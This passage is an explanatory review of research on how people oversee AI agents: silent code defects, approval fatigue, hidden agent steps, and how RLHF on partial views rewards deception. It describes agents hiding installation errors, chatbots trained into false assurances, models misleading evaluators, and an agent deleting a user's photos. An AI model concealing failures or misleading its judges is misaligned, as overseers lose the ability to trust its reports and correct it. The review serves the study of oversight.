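Few participants therefore failed to check at all. The usual mistake was to run a check that would have given the same result with or without the defect. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which let the agent choose what to examine. Five had the evidence in front of them but did not recognise it, as happened with a few of the students in the spacecraft simulation.

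The subtlety of a defect strongly affected whether participants fixed it. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect in code for merging overlapping classes, where a wrong comparison sign made the code also merge classes that ran back to back. An average detection rate for silent defects therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers choose.

More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

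Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. In 79% of failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were barely more confident when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for fixed defects and 3.5 for missed ones.

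Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped, but the 10.8 minutes include the time they spent repairing the code.

### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. They checked about as often in both rounds, but in the second their checks more often addressed the requirement that had failed, and they interpreted the results better. Between the rounds, they had seen how their first three solutions performed. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The improvement could come from this feedback, from practice or from suspicion of the experiment. The first-round rate of 28% is probably closer to ordinary work, where supervisors don't regularly get such feedback.

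A visible failure might also make people more careful with the next piece of work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly restores attention, and that a single success is enough to undo the effect.

The figures only partly fit that explanation. When the silent defect came before the visible one in the same round, participants fixed 39%. If a failure gave a temporary boost that then wore off, detection should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The lower figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed between the groups, so chance or harder defects may have produced much of the gap. The comparison is also complicated by the order of the conditions, which was the same in both rounds, and by the fact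 that every participant had already met a visible failure by the second round. The counts also disagree slightly, since 12 fixes and one fix after a visible failure total 13, while the overall rate of 40% corresponds to 14.

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible defects themselves but give no detection rate, so we can't tell how much better people did with them. A rate would mean little anyway, because a comment told participants what was wrong and they could not move on until the checks passed.

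The experiment therefore doesn't show how many silent defects people missed because they lacked a warning. The silent and visible defects were also different bugs. In the gym task, the silent one mishandled refunds, while the visible one returned an empty result when there were charges to add up. Anyone who ran the code could have noticed the empty result without a failed check. To isolate the effect of the missing information, researchers would have to give two groups the same refund defect and show only one group a failed check. A third group that saw a failed check but no comment would let them separate the effect of an alert from that of a diagnosis, a distinction that mattered for faint autopilot failures.

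### How developers check agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked, and those who did mainly glanced at its log. The developers put more effort into agreeing on a plan beforehand and reviewing the code afterwards.

The agents produced more code than the developers could comfortably read, so the developers used shortcuts. Some judged the work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed the agent's summaries and its list of changes. When the code used a library or language they did not know, they tended to trust the agent. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although agents that share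 a weakness can agree on a wrong answer.

Several of these shortcuts would miss the errors described above. The plan for the pizza order could have been perfect, and the code that ignored refunds passed its tests. One developer argued that with complete tests, nobody would need to read the code. That is true if the tests cover everything the customer wants, but someone must then review the tests as carefully as they would have reviewed the code.

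Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The developers varied their effort with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Developers also gave agents small tasks, which made it less risky to skip live monitoring. These accounts date from mid-2025, before longer autonomous runs became common, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company. Interviews cannot measure how many errors the developers missed.

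Such misses also happen outside experiments. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI systems with varying degrees of independence. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 38, users could not tell what the system was doing, had done or would do next. The categories overlap, and public reports can't establish how common each problem is.

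Two of the cases closely resemble the experiments. In one, an agent made by Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. No step in building and publishing the software caught this silent defect, and more than 170 applications were released with it. In the other, a user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. A complete log might have helped the user, but only if they had read it before the files were gone.

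### Approving actions one at a time

A supervisor can also review an agent's actions before they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked its users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake.

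An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The dangerous command was in the request itself, so nobody withheld the decisive information. People apparently stopped reading. The decline over a session suggests that each harmless request makes the next one easier to approve, but Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. None of the testers had their own code at risk, so people working on real projects might do better.

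An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People had blocked only six of the 116 that it let through, so human review of the commands that passed would have added little. Anthropic does not report how often the check would have blocked safe commands, so readers cannot calculate its sensitivity. The company also used these results to justify a change to its product.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Users in this mode no longer see each action before it happens. They mainly hear about blocked actions that the agent cannot work around, and then review the finished work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

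Mitchell and colleagues propose a different remedy for fatigue, which is to interrupt supervisors at carefully chosen points in ways that make them think. The experiment tested frequent, routine requests, so it does not count against that proposal. If fatigue comes from the number of harmless requests, asking only about the few actions that matter might restore some attention. The higher rejection rate for plans is at least consistent with this.

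### Hiding the agent's steps by default

Companies also decide how much of an agent's activity to show while it works. Earlier versions of Claude Code listed each file the agent read and how many lines it inspected, according to a comparison by Tessl, a company that makes tools for managing agents' skills. In early 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a line such as "Read 3 files", which users could expand with a keyboard shortcut.

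Developers objected to the shorter display, according to The Register's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*. They used the file names for security checks and to notice early that the agent had misunderstood a request. Anthropic's lead for Claude Code answered that the shorter display let people concentrate on code changes and command output. He said on a forum, posting as bcherny, that a "verbose" setting would still show the full file paths. One user in the same discussion said they used the file names to decide when to interrupt the agent and give it more information.

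Research gives some support to both sides. Long logs make important details hard to find, and most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. But file names are short, and an unexpected one can reveal that the agent is working on the wrong thing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared displays, but their results can't resolve the disagreement because their participants reviewed finished work, while the users who complained wanted to stop mistakes in progress. Moving the names behind a shortcut also makes every check take slightly more effort.

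Another release of Claude Code turned off summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive sessions, and Anthropic again provided a setting to restore them. A later change instead required that users be able to see the full details of an action before approving it. Users can review actions that the automated check recently blocked and approve them individually, but since 30 October 2026 Claude Code has refused the approval if the user cannot read the whole action, even if only because the terminal window is too short, according to the release notes (Anthropic, 2026).

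## What happens when models are trained on judgements made from partial information

A supervisor who accepts a wrong output usually harms only the task at hand. If a company uses that judgement to train a model, the mistake can also affect the model's later behaviour. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score. Training then adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

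Theorists usually describe the choices with a simple formula. Let G(s) be the return of a run s, meaning the total value to the judge of everything that happened in it. The probability that the judge prefers run s to run s′ is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β[G(s) − G(s′)]))

where β measures how consistently the judge picks the better run. With enough comparisons, the training program can work out the difference in return between any two runs, and therefore which behaviour is best. This assumes that the judge sees everything that happened.

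In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when models are trained on the judgements of people who have only partial information. One of their examples is ChatGPT, whose users rated answers without seeing the web pages it had read.

### What the judge believes happened

Their model has four parts:

- The run, s, includes every event, whether or not the judge can see it.
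- The observation, O(s), is what the judge sees, such as a log. Different runs can produce the same log.
- The belief, B(s′ | O(s)), is the probability the judge gives to each run s′ after seeing that log.
- The estimated return, G_obs(s), is the average return of those possible runs, weighted by the judge's belief.

In symbols,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum covers all possible runs s′. The judge now chooses according to G_obs instead of G. The training program still assumes that the judge saw everything, so it learns G_obs and treats it as the true return.

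A policy, π, is a model's rule for choosing actions. Its average true return is J(π), and the judge's average estimate of that return is J_obs(π). Training searches for the policy with the highest J_obs.

### A hidden failure

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. The agent can add an instruction that hides any error message. With one set of the paper's values, half of the attempts to install CUDA succeed. When only the driver installation appears in the log, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after installing the driver and that it hid a failed attempt to install CUDA.

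| After installing the driver | Log entry about CUDA | True return | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | None | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | None | 1 | −2 |

A hidden failure is one point worse than a visible one, because the judge dislikes concealment, but it looks two points better to the judge. If β is 1, the judge prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time, while a judge who saw both runs in full would prefer it 27% of the time.

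An agent that shows its errors has an average return of 3.5, which the judge estimates correctly. An agent that hides them has an average return of only 3, but the judge estimates it at 4.5, so training favours hiding. A visible success still scores far more than a hidden failure, but hiding raises the average estimate because it removes evidence of failures while leaving successes visible.

Suspicion protects the judge less than one might expect. With these values, hiding looks better to the judge unless they think that more than five in six such logs conceal a failure. Once the agent always hides its errors, every such log conceals a failure, and a judge who still puts the chance at 50% is relying on an outdated record.

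Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J, and the problem disappears, if the judge knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly about it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a person working with an assistant that limits what they see. The limited view makes someone who knows the assistant's policy less certain, but they can still form accurate probabilities. In practice, judges rarely know the policy, and it keeps changing during training.

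Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person sometimes does best by limiting what the person sees. For example, it may simplify a choice for someone who makes more mistakes when given complete information. A model that withholds information therefore does not necessarily have bad goals.

### The two distortions

Lang and colleagues measure the judge's mistakes about a run with two quantities:

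E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺ is how much the judge overestimates the run, and E⁻ is how much the judge underestimates it. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are their averages over the runs that a policy π produces.

Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy looks better because it makes the judge overestimate how well things went. A policy π shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy π_ref if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). In the CUDA example, hiding errors raises Ē⁺ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition concerns the policy's effect on the judge's beliefs and does not require an intention to deceive.

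Overjustification means that the judge underestimates the agent's work less than under the reference policy, Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref), but the agent's true performance is worse, J(π) < J(π_ref). In the paper's other example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for it, or stop. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log, which the judge would rather not read. Counting only what happens after Python is installed, a success is worth 5 without the log and 4 with it, a failure is worth −1, and stopping is worth 0. Half of the attempts succeed, and the judge can always see failures.

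The best policy depends on how the judge interprets silence. The table compares a sceptical judge, who thinks there is a 10% chance that silence means success, with a trusting one, who thinks the chance is 90%.

| Policy | True average | Sceptical judge's estimate | Trusting judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
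| Stop without installing | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Feedback from the sceptical judge trains the agent to produce the long log, which loses it half a point. Feedback from the trusting judge trains it to skip the installation, because doing nothing looks like a quiet success. Skipping the installation is deceptive inflation, but it also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the judge no longer underestimates anything and the true return is lower. That definition therefore covers more than giving up return to show good work.

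### What the theorem proves

Suppose that a truly optimal policy, π*, does not look optimal to the judge, and that another policy, π_obs, looks optimal but is not. Then, by the theorem, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the difference J_obs − J, which is larger for π_obs than for π* because π_obs looks better but is actually worse. For any policy, this difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so π_obs must have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

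This argument needs no assumptions about human psychology. Applying the theorem to training does require assumptions, to ensure that training maximises J_obs. The same events must always produce the same observation. The judge must choose according to the formula, with fixed values and beliefs, and the training program must have unlimited comparisons and find the best policy. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the judge optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

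Under the theorem, training can still succeed when the judge has only a partial view. In the CUDA example, a sufficiently suspicious judge would train the agent to show its errors, which is the right policy. The theorem also does not establish how often either distortion occurs with real judges.

### Correcting for a known blind spot

Developers who know what the judge sees and believes could look for the true returns that would explain the judge's choices. This works only if no other returns would explain them equally well. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine G up to a constant and any added function G′ that belongs to

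ker B ∩ im Γ

The first set, ker B, contains changes to the returns that average to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge observes. The second, im Γ, contains returns that are sums of rewards for the individual states in a run. If the sets share only zero, the judge's choices determine the best policy.

In the NumPy example, the sceptical judge's estimate can be corrected. The judge values silence at 0.5, which must equal 10% of the value of a quiet success plus 90% of the value of stopping. Other logs that leave the judge in no doubt establish that stopping is worth 0, so a quiet success must be worth 5.

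In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned on error hiding, so the judge's choices depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the judge thinks them equally likely, true returns of 11 for both would lead to the same choices as invented returns of 31 with hiding and −9 without it, because both pairs average 11. A model trained on the invented returns would hide its errors, and more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

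Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated judge. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four, and corrected training produced the right one in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the returns ambiguous. They also give an example where returns that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than ordinary training does. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, but this is guaranteed only when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns.

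Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a judge's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, because nobody could list the probability that a real judge gives to every possible run. They recount a 2017 case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong movement. A developer who knew about the illusion could treat that approval as a reward for grasping instead.

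Lang and Forré prove that a developer can use an inexact model of the judge if it can represent every set of values and judgements compatible with the judge's real beliefs and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

Some difficulties would remain even with full information. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. For instance, a judge might approve a short route along a cliff edge without realising that the trained agent will steer less precisely.

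### Evidence from trained models

The robot hand example shows that a misleading view can corrupt feedback from real people, but Lang and Forré give no error rates for it. The 36 programmers fixed fewer than half of the silent defects in an agent's code, which shows that people miss hidden failures, but nobody trained a model on their verdicts.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots that could see products' features while the customer could not. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the purchase met their needs. A language model played the customer during training, but 200 people then tested the two chatbots across ten shopping scenarios.

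| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of their decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings could not distinguish a chatbot that helped people from one that misled them. This matches the theory's prediction, although the feedback that caused the difference did not come from people. In the experiment, the chatbot's statements also shaped what the customer believed, an effect that Lang and colleagues deliberately left out.

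*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what one of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings told customers. Before this training, it said that a product had the requested feature in 88% of cases where this was true and 12% where it was false. Afterwards, the figures were 98% and 68%. A "yes" was about seven times as likely for a product with the feature as for one without it before the training, but only 1.4 times as likely afterwards. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 21% to 85%. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had stopped reporting the facts reliably, rather than become confused about them.

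The best-known study with human judges, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), is less secure. People assessed a model's answers about long stories within three minutes, before and after the model was trained. With one of two reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, although training had barely improved the answers. People also became worse at judging code from another model after it learned to write programs that passed simple tests.

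In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the story task. The reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw such a short extract that it usually could not have known the answer. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the sign that the model was exploiting the reward disappeared.

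That sign was also absent when Chandna and colleagues withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the other model again but kept their other changes, so the full text does not alone explain why it disappeared. They reran only one of the training set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers from those particular models, but are weak evidence about ordinary training.

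None of these studies compared a model trained on the choices of human judges who had a full view with one trained on the choices of human judges who had a partial view. The size of the effect with human judges is therefore unknown.

### Giving the judge the whole run

Showing the judge more is an alternative to modelling what the judge believes. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), language models judged runs from a simulated support desk, some with a fault that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged faulty runs no more often than clean ones, because these faults changed nothing it could see. A judge told to check each step flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. A smaller model could not tell faulty runs from clean ones, so access to the steps helps only a judge that can interpret them.

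Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train the agent with a monitor that reads the whole run and reports any deception. A verifier checks the report, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. In the CUDA example, hiding errors raises the apparent score by one point on average and produces a hidden failure in half of the runs. If the monitor caught every such failure, the penalty for each would have to exceed two points to outweigh the average gain from hiding errors.

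Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent's best policy is honest. The result holds with an imperfect verifier if its errors are small enough and the penalty still outweighs the gain from deception. In experiments with small language models, the method reduced deception and improved honest task success more than the alternatives, even when the monitor was less capable than the agent. The method did not use human judges. The proof assumes that the monitor sees everything relevant, including the effects of the agent's actions. A monitor with only the action log would have found nothing wrong with the pizza order.
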